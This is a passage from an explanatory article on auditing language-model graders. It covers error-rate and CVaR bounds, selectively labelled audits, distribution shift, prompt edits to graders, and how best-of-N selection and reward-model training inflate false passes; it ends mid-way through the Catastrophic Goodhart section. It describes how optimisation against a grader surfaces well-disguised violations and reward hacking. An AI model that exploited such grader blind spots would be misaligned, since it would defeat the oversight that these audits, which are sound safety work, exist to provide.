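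To save computation, the paper suggests generating responses until one scores below λ. In calibration, however, each prompt had at most 32 candidate responses and counted as a loss of 0 if none qualified. A system that keeps generating will eventually answer some of those prompts, and calibration did not measure how bad those answers are. The guarantee carries over only if the system declines to answer wherever it would have done so in calibration.

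The company can adapt the method to its grader by defining the loss differently. If the grader passes an output and no person reviews it, the loss is the severity the experts assign to the violation. If a person reviews the output, the loss is 0, on the assumption that reviewers are always right. Sending more outputs to people can then never raise any loss, so the CVaR over all outputs can't rise either.

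### Limiting the error rate of the verdicts that stand

Researchers who study graders more often limit the error rate among the verdicts that people don't review. That rate isn't necessarily monotonic in the number of verdicts sent to review, because sending correct ones raises the error rate among the rest.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies such a limit to graders that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The grader first gives a verdict from memory. Its uncertainty is measured as the entropy of its probabilities for "true" and "false", which is highest when the two are equal. If the uncertainty is above one threshold, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. If the uncertainty is still above a second threshold, the system gives no verdict and marks the case for human review. The researchers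 left these cases out and did not have people review them.

The tests used 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, randomly split 100 times into equal halves for calibration and testing. Four small open models, including Qwen3-8B, graded answers from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, with error limits from 5 to 25 per cent and δ = 0.05. At the 5 per cent limit, even the best combination of grader, answering model and dataset allowed only 21 per cent of verdicts to be accepted without human review. At that rate, the company would have to read 790,000 outputs a month.

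For most of their results, Badshah and colleagues searched every pair of thresholds and chose the pair that kept the most verdicts, without correcting for the search. They acknowledge that the guarantee therefore holds for any pair fixed in advance but not for the pair they selected. With 1,000 calibration cases there can be a million pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for that many raises the minimum number of error-free verdicts needed to meet a 5 per cent error limit from 59 to 328. The table shows the percentage of verdicts kept, before and after correction, when Qwen3-8B graded its own answers.

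| Error limit | TriviaQA | PopQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| 10% | 63 → 1 | 87 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 4 → 0 |
| 15% | 91 → 64 | 100 → 93 | 24 → 0 | 49 → 0 |
| 20% | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 82 → 5 | 74 → 30 |
| 25% | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 80 | 96 → 72 |

Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too strict, since neighbouring pairs keep almost the same verdicts, and that the uncorrected thresholds work in practice because the average error rate on the test questions never exceeded the limit. But the guarantee concerns how often the error rate exceeds the limit, not its average. At a 10 per cent limit, several graders averaged 9 per cent errors with a standard deviation of 1 or 2 points between splits, so the measured rate probably exceeded 10 per cent in a sizeable minority of splits. Some of that variation is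 noise from the test questions. Testing a short list of pairs in a fixed order would have kept the guarantee and been much less strict than correcting for a million pairs.

The search results seem to help less than the paper claims. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA at the 20 per cent limit, adding the second stage raised the share of verdicts that stood from 5 to 74 per cent. The paper attributes such gains to the retrieved evidence. But in one control, the researchers used the second prompt with no search results in it, and 57 per cent of verdicts still stood. Most of the gain in this case therefore came from the different prompt. (All three figures are uncorrected.)

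The limits are also measured against labels from another language model, which compared each answer with a list of correct ones. When the researchers instead required an exact match with the list, the share of a larger grader's verdicts accepted on Natural Questions at a 15 per cent limit fell from 56 per cent to 0. A company that calibrates a threshold on cheap labels gets a guarantee only about agreement with those labels.

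### When confidence is a poor guide

A confidence threshold is useful only if confident verdicts are more often right. In 2025, Jung, Brahman and Choi proposed a threshold rule for graders that choose the better of two responses, and assumed that disagreement with people tends to rise as the threshold loosens. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this assumption can fail. With Llama3-8B as the grader on Chatbot Arena, for example, a stricter threshold did not always increase agreement with people.

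They therefore trained a small neural network to produce a better confidence score. The network takes the grader's probabilities under many sets of example judgements and learns to rank verdicts that match the human choice above verdicts that don't, by a margin that it adjusts during training. It needs about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset. For Llama3-70B on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with pairs of responses, the network reduced the share of verdict pairs ranked in the wrong order from 38 to 28 per cent, where random ordering would give 50. Across all graders and datasets, the share was still between 21 and 36 per cent.

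Jin and colleagues then used the new score in chains of three graders, each passing its uncertain cases to the next. They set a target of 85 per cent agreement with people and used 500 calibration cases. Because δ was 0.1, at least 90 per cent of the 1,000 random splits should have met the target.

| Dataset | Stronger chain: verdicts that stood | Stronger chain: splits that met the target | Weaker chain: verdicts that stood | Weaker chain: splits that met the target |
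|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 38.4% | 94.8% | 54.5% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 36.9% | 51.6% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.4% | 92.7% | 85.2% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR | 47.6% | 79.2% | 58.9% | 64.3% |

The new score did better than every alternative in the comparison, but only two of the eight results reach 90 per cent. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to risk that isn't monotonic. By the argument in *Learn then Test*, if the graders' thresholds are tested in a fixed order, the guarantee holds whether or not the risk is monotonic, so that can't be the cause. Chance in the test data explains part of the shortfall, since a rule with a true agreement just above 85 per cent will often measure below it. But chance can't explain the result on HH-RLHF with the graders' own probabilities as the confidence score, where 58.6 per cent of the stronger chain's verdicts stood and none of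 the 1,000 splits met the target.

The chain itself may be a cause. If the second grader's threshold comes from all the calibration cases, it may not hold for the harder cases that the first grader passes on. Badshah and colleagues avoid this problem by counting both stages' errors together for each pair of thresholds, and auditors of a chain should do the same.

### Confident errors

Even a valid limit on the error rate can leave the worst errors in place. Suppose grader F makes 80,000 errors on the month's 1,000,000 outputs. Of these, 78,000 are false fails with a loss of 0.05 each, and 2,000 are severe false passes with a loss of 1 each. The grader has low confidence in many of the false fails but high confidence in the severe false passes, because those violations are well disguised as ordinary harmless replies.

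The company sets a 5 per cent error limit and finds a threshold that sends 100,000 outputs to human review, including 42,000 of the false fails. The other 900,000 verdicts contain 38,000 errors, or 4.2 per cent. In a calibration sample of 10,000, about 9,000 verdicts would go unreviewed, with about 380 errors among them, which gives an upper bound of 4.6 per cent on the error rate. The threshold meets the limit and reviewers correct more than half of the grader's errors, but all 2,000 severe false passes go unreviewed.

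The company could instead have people read the outputs that a second model flags as possible severe false passes. The results are quite different if, as in the earlier example, that model flags 50,000 outputs and catches 90 per cent of the severe false passes. The table gives the CVaR over all outputs at β = 0.05, with a loss of 0 for every output a person reads.

| Outputs that people read | Number read | Error rate of the other verdicts | Severe false passes left | CVaR |
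|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0% | 2,000 | 0.088 |
| Those with the lowest confidence | 100,000 | 4.2% | 2,000 | 0.076 |
| Those the second model flags | 50,000 | 8.2% | 200 | 0.054 |

Reading the flagged outputs takes half as much work and removes nine in ten of the most severe errors, but it fails the 5 per cent limit. A company that cares mainly about severe errors should therefore set its limit on the CVaR or on the rate of severe false passes.

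Changing the limit won't help if the company keeps the same confidence score. If the severe false passes are among the grader's most confident verdicts, a calibration with a strict limit on them will fail at the first threshold, and people will have to read everything. The second model's flags can avoid this problem because they depend on signs of a violation, not on the grader's confidence. If the flags are fixed before anyone looks at the labels, the auditor can certify a policy of reviewing the flagged verdicts from the same 10,000 labels. The sample should contain about two unflagged severe false passes, which would give an upper bound of 0.063 per cent, or 630 a month.

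## When the audited outputs differ from the outputs graded later

A company that already pays people to review the outputs its grader fails can't use those reviews to audit false passes, the errors that let violations through. Suppose the grader fails 30,000 of the month's 1,000,000 outputs and people read all 30,000. They will find every false fail, but all the false passes are among the 970,000 outputs that nobody reads. After a year, the company has 360,000 expert labels, 36 times the auditor's budget, but no evidence about false passes.

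A similar problem arises when the outputs change after a sound audit. In both cases, the labelled outputs differ from the ones the company wants to know about, and the error probability δ does not account for the difference.

### Labels that depend on the grader's verdict

Statisticians call labels selective when earlier decisions determine which cases get one. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) works out what can be learned about CVaR from such labels. The paper is about predictors, such as a model that estimates whether a borrower will default, but its simplest example applies equally to graders.

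Two predictors guess an outcome that is either 0 or 1. One always guesses 0 and the other always guesses 1. The evaluator knows the outcome in only a quarter of cases, and half of those outcomes are 0, so each predictor is wrong in half of the known cases. The tail fraction β is 0.5.

| Hidden outcomes | CVaR of the predictor that always guesses 0 | CVaR of the predictor that always guesses 1 |
|---|---|---|
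| All 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| All 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

If every hidden outcome is 0, the predictor that guesses 0 is wrong in 12.5 per cent of all cases, so its CVaR is 0.125/β = 0.25. The other predictor is wrong in 87.5 per cent of cases, which is more than β, so its CVaR is 1. If every hidden outcome is 1, the ranking reverses. More records of the same kind would only confirm that each predictor is wrong in half of the checked cases.

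### Limiting how different the hidden cases can be

The evaluator has to assume something about the hidden cases to rule out either extreme. Mansouri assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, the odds of outcome 1 in the hidden cases are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in the labelled ones. The odds are the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. If half of the labelled cases have outcome 1, then Γ = 2 means that between one third and two thirds of the hidden ones do. Setting Γ = 1 assumes that hidden and labelled cases with the same features have the same outcomes on average.

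With Γ = 2, each predictor in the example is wrong in 37.5 to 62.5 per cent of all cases, so each has a CVaR between 0.75 and 1. We still can't rank them from the records, but we can now rule out a CVaR of 0.25.

The calculation is simple because the outcome has only two values, so the evaluator knows both possible losses for every hidden case. To find the upper end of the interval, the evaluator gives the outcome with the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows, then calculates CVaR as usual. For the lower end, the evaluator gives that outcome the lowest probability allowed. Changing the threshold w never reverses which outcome has the larger loss, so the same probabilities give the worst case at every threshold. Mansouri proves that the interval can't be narrower without more information, because every value in it is the CVaR of some population that fits both the records and Γ.

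In another of Mansouri's examples, a predictor gives every case a 20 per cent probability of outcome 1. Its squared-error loss is 0.04 if the outcome is 0 and 0.64 if it is 1. The evaluator has labels for half of the cases, and a third of those have outcome 1. With Γ = 2, between 20 and 50 per cent of the hidden cases have outcome 1, and the CVaR over all cases at β = 0.5 is between 0.36 and 0.54.

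A larger sample doesn't narrow this interval, because its width comes from hidden labels. When Mansouri increased the number of records from 1,000 to 100,000 in simulations with Γ = 2, the reported interval, which also allows for sampling error, narrowed from an average width of 0.61 to 0.15. The part due to hidden labels stayed at 0.095, so even unlimited data would not have reduced the width below that.

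### Recovering hidden labels

Mansouri then tested which hidden labels are most worth recovering, using 53,367 loans from the lending company LendingClub. All the outcomes were known, but Mansouri hid about 55 per cent of them, with defaults more likely to be hidden, so that the true Γ was 3. The loss was the squared difference between a model's predicted probability of default and the outcome, and β was 0.05.

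At a fixed threshold, the gap between the upper and lower bounds is a sum over the hidden loans. Each loan contributes the width of the range of default probabilities that Γ allows for it, multiplied by how much its outcome would change the loss above the threshold. Recovering the labels of the roughly 16 per cent of hidden loans with the largest contributions removed a median of 61 per cent of the gap. Recovering the same number at random removed 16 per cent. Recovering labels for the loans the model was least sure about removed almost nothing, because a prediction near 0.5 has a similar loss whether or not the borrower defaults.

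But the comparison undervalues random sampling. It keeps the original Γ limits on every still-hidden loan, so each recovered label provides information only about its own loan. Yet 16 per cent of the hidden loans is about 4,700. If the auditor picks them at random, their losses are a fair sample of those on all the hidden loans, and the ordinary bounds apply without any Γ. Mansouri acknowledges that a random audit can reveal more than this calculation uses.

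The results also depend heavily on the choice of Γ. When Mansouri assumed Γ = 1 for these loans, the method ranked the models in all 120 comparisons and got 16 of them wrong. With the correct value of 3, it made no mistakes but left 83 comparisons undecided. Outside an experiment nobody knows the correct value, but an auditor can start from a plausible range of failure rates. If 10 per cent of labelled cases are failures and the rate among similar hidden cases could be anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent, Γ has to be at least 2.25.

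### What carries over to graders

The warning about rankings applies here too, because two graders can have identical records on the outputs people reviewed but very different CVaRs on all outputs. The interval also works for a pass/fail grader if each output has only two possible losses, one for each reference label. With several grades of severity, there are more than two possible losses, and Mansouri says this case would need a new proof.

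The method requires every kind of case to have some chance of getting a label, so it doesn't work for a company that reviews only failed outputs. The company has no labelled passes, so there are no odds for Γ to multiply. Mansouri's analysis of real loan applications has the same problem. In 2012, LendingClub issued loans to 53,367 applicants in the data and rejected 337,277. Of three models, the one that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest CVaR on the issued loans (0.66) but the highest in the estimate for all applicants at Γ = 1 (0.81). But 46 per cent of applicants had recorded credit scores below 660, and none of them received a loan. For those applicants, the estimate is an extrapolation with no labels to check it against, and the paper's guarantee doesn't apply.

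Some companies do review a few passed outputs, for example when users complain about them. They could then use Γ in principle, but the interval would probably be too wide to be useful. Suppose experts find that 20 per cent of the passed outputs that users complained about are real violations, while the true rate among the other passed outputs is 1 per cent. The odds differ by a factor of about 25. A Γ of 25 would allow the true rate, but also a rate of 86 per cent.

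The better solution is to send the experts a random sample of passed outputs, whether or not anyone has complained about them. The auditor then knows each output's chance of selection and doesn't need to guess how hidden outputs differ from labelled ones.

Even a random sample can have missing labels, because users delete conversations or experts skip the hardest cases. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 outputs and gets 9,900 labels, none of them a severe false pass. Without knowing why the other 100 are missing, the auditor can guarantee a valid bound only by counting all of them as failures with a loss of 1. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.03 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. The bound on CVaR rises from 0.006 to about 0.24, which is worse than the 0.2 a grader would get by passing everything. Tracking down the last 100 labels is therefore far more useful than drawing another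 100 outputs.

### An audit that looked only at failures

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a real example of selective labels, in which the grader is a set of software tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of a bug, and writes a fix without seeing the tests. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

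OpenAI audited the 138 problems, 27.6 per cent of the set, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description didn't mention, so valid fixes that used another name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other problems.

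The 59.4 per cent figure applies to the problems OpenAI audited, and the share among all 500 may differ. OpenAI chose problems that a model had failed, and tests that reject correct fixes make models fail, so the audited problems probably have more of these flaws than the rest. The audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16.4 per cent of the full set is flawed. The share could be as high as 89 per cent, because the audit's sample doesn't rule out flaws in all of the other 362 problems.

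A random sample of the same size would have been less efficient at finding flaws but would have given an upper limit on the share of flawed problems in the full set. If 23 of 138 randomly chosen problems (about 17 per cent) had been flawed, the exact binomial upper bound would have been about 23 per cent.

The audit also provides little evidence about false passes, because it left out the problems that o3 seemed to solve. Tests that accept wrong fixes are more likely to be found among those problems. A model's success doesn't show that the tests were fair, either. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve. On one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning when the software had introduced it. A model that has seen the original fix in training can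 pass tests that would reject other correct fixes.

These percentages are shares of problems, so they don't measure how often the tests misjudge a fix. A flawed set of tests still gives the right verdict on a fix that is wrong. To measure that error rate, the engineers would have had to label a random sample of the submitted fixes.

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. When OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, it used an automated pipeline to search model attempts, task details and records of failures for likely flaws. Records of failures can reveal tests that reject good fixes, but they are unlikely to reveal tests that accept bad ones.

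### CVaR as protection against a changed mix of outputs

Suppose now that the auditor has labelled a proper random sample of this month's outputs, and the company wants to know how the grader will do next month. Part of the answer comes from another way of writing CVaR, which mathematicians call its dual form:

CVaR = the largest E[hL] over all weights h with 0 ≤ h ≤ 1/β and E[h] = 1.

A weight of 3 means that kind of output becomes three times as common, and a weight of 0 means it disappears. The weights average 1 because the shares of all outputs must still add up to 100 per cent. CVaR is therefore the highest average loss that a change in the mix can produce if no kind of output becomes more than 1/β times as common. Pariente and Indelman trace this form to work by Artzner and colleagues in 1999.

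The proof is short. For any threshold w and any allowed weights,

E[hL] = w + E[h(L − w)] ≤ w + E[(L − w)+]/β.

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The inequality holds because replacing L − w with (L − w)+ can't lower the average, and no weight exceeds 1/β. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that the minimum of the right-hand side over w is CVaR, so no such reweighting can give an average loss above CVaR. Giving a weight of 1/β to the worst fraction β of outputs and 0 to the others gives an average loss equal to CVaR.

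At β = 0.05, the limit on the weights is 20. Grader B from the first example, which passes 2,000 of the month's 10,000 violations, has an average loss of 0.0029 and a CVaR of 0.058. If violations become 20 times as common next month, rising from 1 to 20 per cent of outputs, and their mix stays the same, B's average loss rises to about 0.041. It would reach 0.058 only if all the outputs that B gets wrong became 20 times as common.

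This makes the CVaR bound useful even when the sample contains no failures. For result A, next month's average loss stays below the bound of 0.006 unless some kind of output becomes more than 20 times as common. To allow for increases of up to 100 times, the auditor would use β = 0.01, and the bound would be 0.03.

The auditor can also bound next month's CVaR. Averaging over next month's worst 5 per cent gives those outputs a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. If no kind of output becomes more than 4 times as common, this is equivalent to giving this month's outputs weights of up to 4 × 20 = 80. Next month's CVaR at β = 0.05 is therefore at most this month's CVaR at β = 1/80 = 0.0125. For result A, the bound is 0.0003 / 0.0125 = 0.024.

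The limit on the weights has to hold for every kind of output, however narrowly defined. Without expert labels, the auditor can check whether the mix of languages, topics and reply lengths has changed between months. But these checks might not reveal that one well-disguised type of violation has become 50 times as common, and the total share of violations could stay the same. People who search for replies that the grader wrongly passes, or developers who train a model on the grader's scores, can easily cause a change of this size.

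### Outputs that the audited population did not contain

Reweighting can't account for a kind of output that was absent from the audited month. If no output that month was in Turkish, Turkish has a share of 0, and multiplying 0 by 20 still gives 0. The upper confidence bound does allow for kinds of output that were among the month's million but missing from the sample, because the auditor could have drawn them. For example, a random sample of 10,000 will usually miss a type that makes up 1 in 100,000 outputs, but the bound still allows for it.

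If new kinds of output make up only a small share of the total, the auditor can still get a bound by assuming the worst about them. The weighted average that Pariente and Indelman derived for the shifted distribution works here too, with ε now the share of next month's outputs that belong to a new kind. The maximum loss b has weight ε/β, and the old CVaR at tail fraction β − ε has the remaining weight. This holds provided the grader's losses on the other outputs are distributed as before. Suppose 1 per cent of next month's outputs are in Turkish. At β = 0.05 and b = 1, the bound for result A becomes

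0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.0003 / 0.04) = 0.206,

compared with 0.006 without the new language. If only 0.1 per cent of the outputs are in Turkish, the bound is 0.026. If the new share is 5 per cent or more, it fills the whole tail and the bound is 1.

The company can avoid this increase by having people check all Turkish outputs until it has audited the grader on a random sample of them. If 1 per cent of outputs are in Turkish, people would have to read 10,000 a month. This works only for kinds of output that the company can recognise, and a new way of disguising a dangerous reply would be much harder to spot. If the loss has no maximum, even a very small share of new outputs can raise the CVaR without limit.

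### Error rates that depend on the system being graded

New outputs often come from a model that the company has changed, and an unchanged grader may have different error rates on them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* studies this problem for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. Evaluators often measure a grader's error rates once on a labelled sample and use them to correct its results for every agent.

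As with the cheap model's flags earlier, the correction calculates the true success rate from the share of attempts that the grader passes. Suppose that in the labelled sample the grader passes a share s = 0.9 of true successes and fails a share t = 0.9 of true failures. A new agent succeeds on 60 per cent of tasks but takes more steps, and the grader passes only 70 per cent of its successes, though t is still 0.9. The grader then passes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46 per cent of its attempts, and the correction gives a success rate of (0.46 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 45 per cent instead of 60. A weaker agent that succeeds on half the tasks, with s and t both still 0.9, would get a correct estimate of 50 per cent and rank above it.

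In general, if the true values for an agent with success rate θ are s′ and t′, the error in its corrected success rate is

[θ(s′ − s) + (1 − θ)(t − t′)] / (s + t − 1).

A larger labelled sample from the old agents gives more precise estimates of s and t but doesn't remove this error. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the grader doesn't reliably remove it either. If the runs are independent and the grader is right 40 per cent of the time on some kind of attempt, the majority verdict is right even less often.

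Large differences in error rates seem to occur. The paper cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled attempts by web agents. Three graders passed 84 to 88 per cent of the successful attempts in the shortest third, but only 18 to 48 per cent of those in the longest third. The researchers didn't repeat that analysis, and they warn that it doesn't show length itself causes the errors.

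In their own test, they simulated four agents and repeated the evaluation 250 times. The fixed correction used the true average error rates from the labelled sample, so all of its remaining error came from applying those rates to different agents.

| Method | Largest average error for any agent | 95% intervals that contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed correction | 0.245 | 1.6% |
| Random audit of each agent | below 0.003 | 93.9% |
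| Random audit with more labels where the grader is uncertain | below 0.003 | 95.0% |

The fixed correction never ranked the four agents correctly. The audits used a method similar to prediction-powered inference, and they worked because the labels came from the agent being evaluated.

The researchers also tried measuring the grader's error rates separately in 48 groups of attempts, divided by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 labels, the groups with at least five successes and five failures covered only 21 per cent of the target attempts. With 4,800 labels, they covered 80 per cent, and the average error was still 0.077. Labelling a random 12 per cent of the target attempts instead gave an average error of about 0.02. The paper doesn't report how many target attempts there were, so we can't tell which method used fewer labels.

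Without an audit of the new agent, the safe choice is to report a range for its success rate. In one example from the paper, successes in the well-covered groups made up an estimated 44.5 per cent of all attempts, and another 20 per cent of attempts were in groups without enough labels. The success rate was therefore between 44.5 per cent, if all of that 20 per cent failed, and 64.5 per cent, if they all succeeded. The true rate was 52.5 per cent. Extrapolating from the short attempts gave 43.1 per cent, which is below this range.

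These are simulations of average success rates, and they treat expert labels as always correct. A rare-failure bound is probably even more sensitive to a change of model, because one new type of well-disguised violation can be enough for the new model to exceed it. Result A applies only to the old chatbot, so the company should draw a fresh random sample after replacing it.

### Changing the grader's instructions

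The grader can also change while the outputs stay the same. None of the bounds for a changed mix apply then, because the loss on each output may be different. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large an effect a small edit can have. Language models marked 570 students' computer vision exams, each scored out of 35. Two people had also marked every exam, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average.

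The standard prompt called the model a strict but fair teaching assistant. The researchers replaced that sentence with three telling the model to be harsh, to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". Everything else stayed the same, including the detailed marking scheme. The table gives the average difference from the human score for some of the models.

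| Grader | Standard prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 20.29 |

Of the 17 open-weight models tested, 14 had an average error of at least 8 points with the harsh prompt, which the researchers counted as unusable. Three of them gave nearly every student zero. The tone mattered little. Replacing "harsh" with another adjective, such as "fair", while keeping the two sentences about withholding credit, changed the error by about 1 to 2 points. The sentence about partial credit alone made two of three models stop grading. It contradicts the marking scheme, which awards partial credit, although Habibullah and colleagues say this conflict doesn't explain all the failures.

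An auditor couldn't have used the models' size, or the effect of the same edit elsewhere, to predict the damage. On a machine learning exam with 1,038 students, the harsh prompt made 10 of the 17 models worse at grading and 7 better. The 7 that improved had been grading too generously, and the harsh prompt happened to cancel this error.

The harsh prompt mostly lowers marks, so in the company's case it would tend to cause false fails. A lenient prompt is more dangerous because it could cause false passes. On the machine learning exam, which is marked out of about 65 points, a lenient prompt raised the average error of Gemini's cheapest version from 7.53 to 17.86. Fine-tuning five small open models on about 3,900 marked examples from the two exams made them much more stable, and the three harsher prompts in the study then changed their average error by at most 0.32 points. These figures are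 average errors on exam marks, so they don't measure how a prompt affects rare failures.

The company should therefore treat the grader as new after any change to its prompt, pass threshold or underlying model. Auditing a changed grader costs much less than auditing the same grader on new outputs, because the reference labels don't depend on the grader. The auditor can run the new version on the same 10,000 outputs and compute a new bound without buying any labels. This works as long as those outputs still represent what the company grades, nobody used their labels to write the new prompt, and the auditor corrects for any choice between several prompts.

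## When outputs are selected or trained to score well

Companies also use graders to choose or improve outputs. The company in the example might have its chatbot write 100 replies to each prompt and send the highest-scoring one, or it might train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. A reply can score highly because it is good or because the grader is wrong about it, so both practices can make false passes more common. A bound from an ordinary random sample can then be far too low, even if the prompts and the grader stay the same.

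### Choosing the best of N outputs

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N candidate replies to a prompt and the system uses the one with the highest score. Suppose a share p of single replies are severe false passes. The chosen reply can be a severe false pass only if at least one of the N candidates is, which has a probability of at most Np. This bound holds for any way of choosing among the candidates, whether or not their errors are independent. For result A, p is at most 0.0003, so at most 3 per cent of replies chosen from 100 candidates are severe false passes.

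The same limit applies to every kind of reply. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that if no two replies have the same score, best-of-N selection produces reply y with probability

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N,

where F(y) is the probability that a single reply scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. The first term is the chance that no candidate beats y, and the second removes the cases in which every candidate scores lower than y. The probability of y in a single attempt is F(y) − F⁻(y). Since a^N − b^N equals a − b times a sum of N terms, none of them above 1, selection makes y at most N times as common.

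The expected loss under best-of-20 selection is therefore at most the CVaR of single replies at β = 1/20 = 0.05, by the dual form of CVaR. For result A, this CVaR is at most 0.006.

If the candidates for each prompt are independent, the failure rate is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is slightly lower than Np. The table gives both limits for result A.

| Candidates per prompt (N) | Np | 1 − (1 − p)^N |
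|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 26% |
| 3,300 | 99% | 63% |
| 10,000 | no limit | 95% |

When N reaches 1/p, or about 3,300, Np is 100 per cent, so there is no guarantee unless the candidates are independent, and even if they are, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Both limits also assume that the auditor sampled single replies from the same model, on the same mix of prompts.

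### How selection finds false passes

The actual failure rate depends on how highly the grader scores the false passes. If it gives well-disguised violations its highest scores, the system will choose one whenever the candidates include one, and the failure rate can reach the limit in the last column.

A system with a pass/fail grader might instead choose at random among the replies that pass. This makes each reply to a prompt at most 1/s times as common as before, where s is the share of replies to that prompt that pass. The company's grader passes nearly everything, so this kind of selection would hardly change its failure rate.

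Random choice is riskier on hard tasks, where few attempts pass. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, and the grader passes every correct answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that the chosen answer is correct as

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a is the share of attempts that are both correct and passed. Here a is 0.02 and s is 0.0298. With one attempt, the system gives a wrong answer about 1 per cent of the time and usually gives none. With 100 attempts, it gives a correct answer 64 per cent of the time and a wrong one 31 per cent of the time, although 87 per cent of such sets contain a correct answer. More attempts can't raise the success rate above a/s, or 67 per cent.

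Iyengar proves that if the system instead picks the highest-scoring answer, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. An ordinary audit provides little information about this share, because few of the labelled outputs score that highly. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a paper on combining unreliable graders, argues that as the number of candidates grows, it becomes acceptable for a grader to reject some correct answers as long as those it accepts are reliable.

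Even a modest grader error rate can greatly reduce the accuracy of the selected answers. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small language model answered 512 school maths questions 32 times each, and a grader chose one answer to each question. A perfect grader chose a correct answer for 77.2 per cent of questions. Flipping 10 per cent of the grader's verdicts reduced this to 53.1 per cent, and flipping 30 per cent reduced it to 28.7 per cent. The model's accuracy with a single attempt was 20.9 per cent.

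Graders' errors also tend to coincide. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the highest achievable success rate if it increases the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts re-check maths answers that an automated verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28 per cent of these answers on prompts where the model needed two attempts to get an accepted answer, 35 per cent where it needed three or four, and 49 per cent where it needed five to eight. These figures suggest that the extra answers a company gets from a larger N are less reliable than the ones it already had, though they don't measure the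 effect of raising N on any one prompt, because each group contains different prompts.

### Training against the grader

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to produce replies that score higher with a reward model, a grader trained on human preferences. This training has no built-in limit on how much more common a reply can become, whereas choosing the best of N replies can make a reply at most N times as common. If training makes each word of a 500-word reply 1 per cent more likely, the whole reply becomes about 145 times as common.

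Developers usually restrain the model by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained and original models. If a reply has probability π under the trained model and π₀ under the original, the KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's replies. Because the divergence averages logarithms, a few replies can become vastly more common without increasing it much.

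Best-of-100 selection shows how little a KL limit alone guarantees. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-N selection is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. For N = 100, this is 3.6. Suppose that training changes the chatbot by the same amount, and that its failure rate beforehand was 0.03 per cent. The highest failure rate q that the KL limit allows is the solution of

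q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = 3.6,

which is 53 per cent. The table compares this with two stricter limits, each set at the highest value possible under best-of-100.

| What the auditor knows about the change | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| The average of ln(π/π₀) is at most 3.6 | 53% |
| The average of π/π₀ is at most 50 | 12% |
| π/π₀ is never above 100 | 3% |

Even a KL divergence of 0.1 would allow 2.8 per cent of replies to be severe false passes, and a divergence of 8.1 would allow every reply to be one. Training may produce far lower rates than these worst cases, but an auditor who knows only the KL divergence can't rule the worst cases out.

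### Catastrophic Goodhart

When scores have no maximum, a KL limit may not even limit the average score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for scores with heavy tails. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a reply and X is the grader's error. Training then tries to maximise

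E[U] − k × KL,

where k sets the strength of the penalty. Their proof constructs a model with a very high average score and almost no KL divergence:

1. Choose a very high score t, and a number c for how much the average score should rise.
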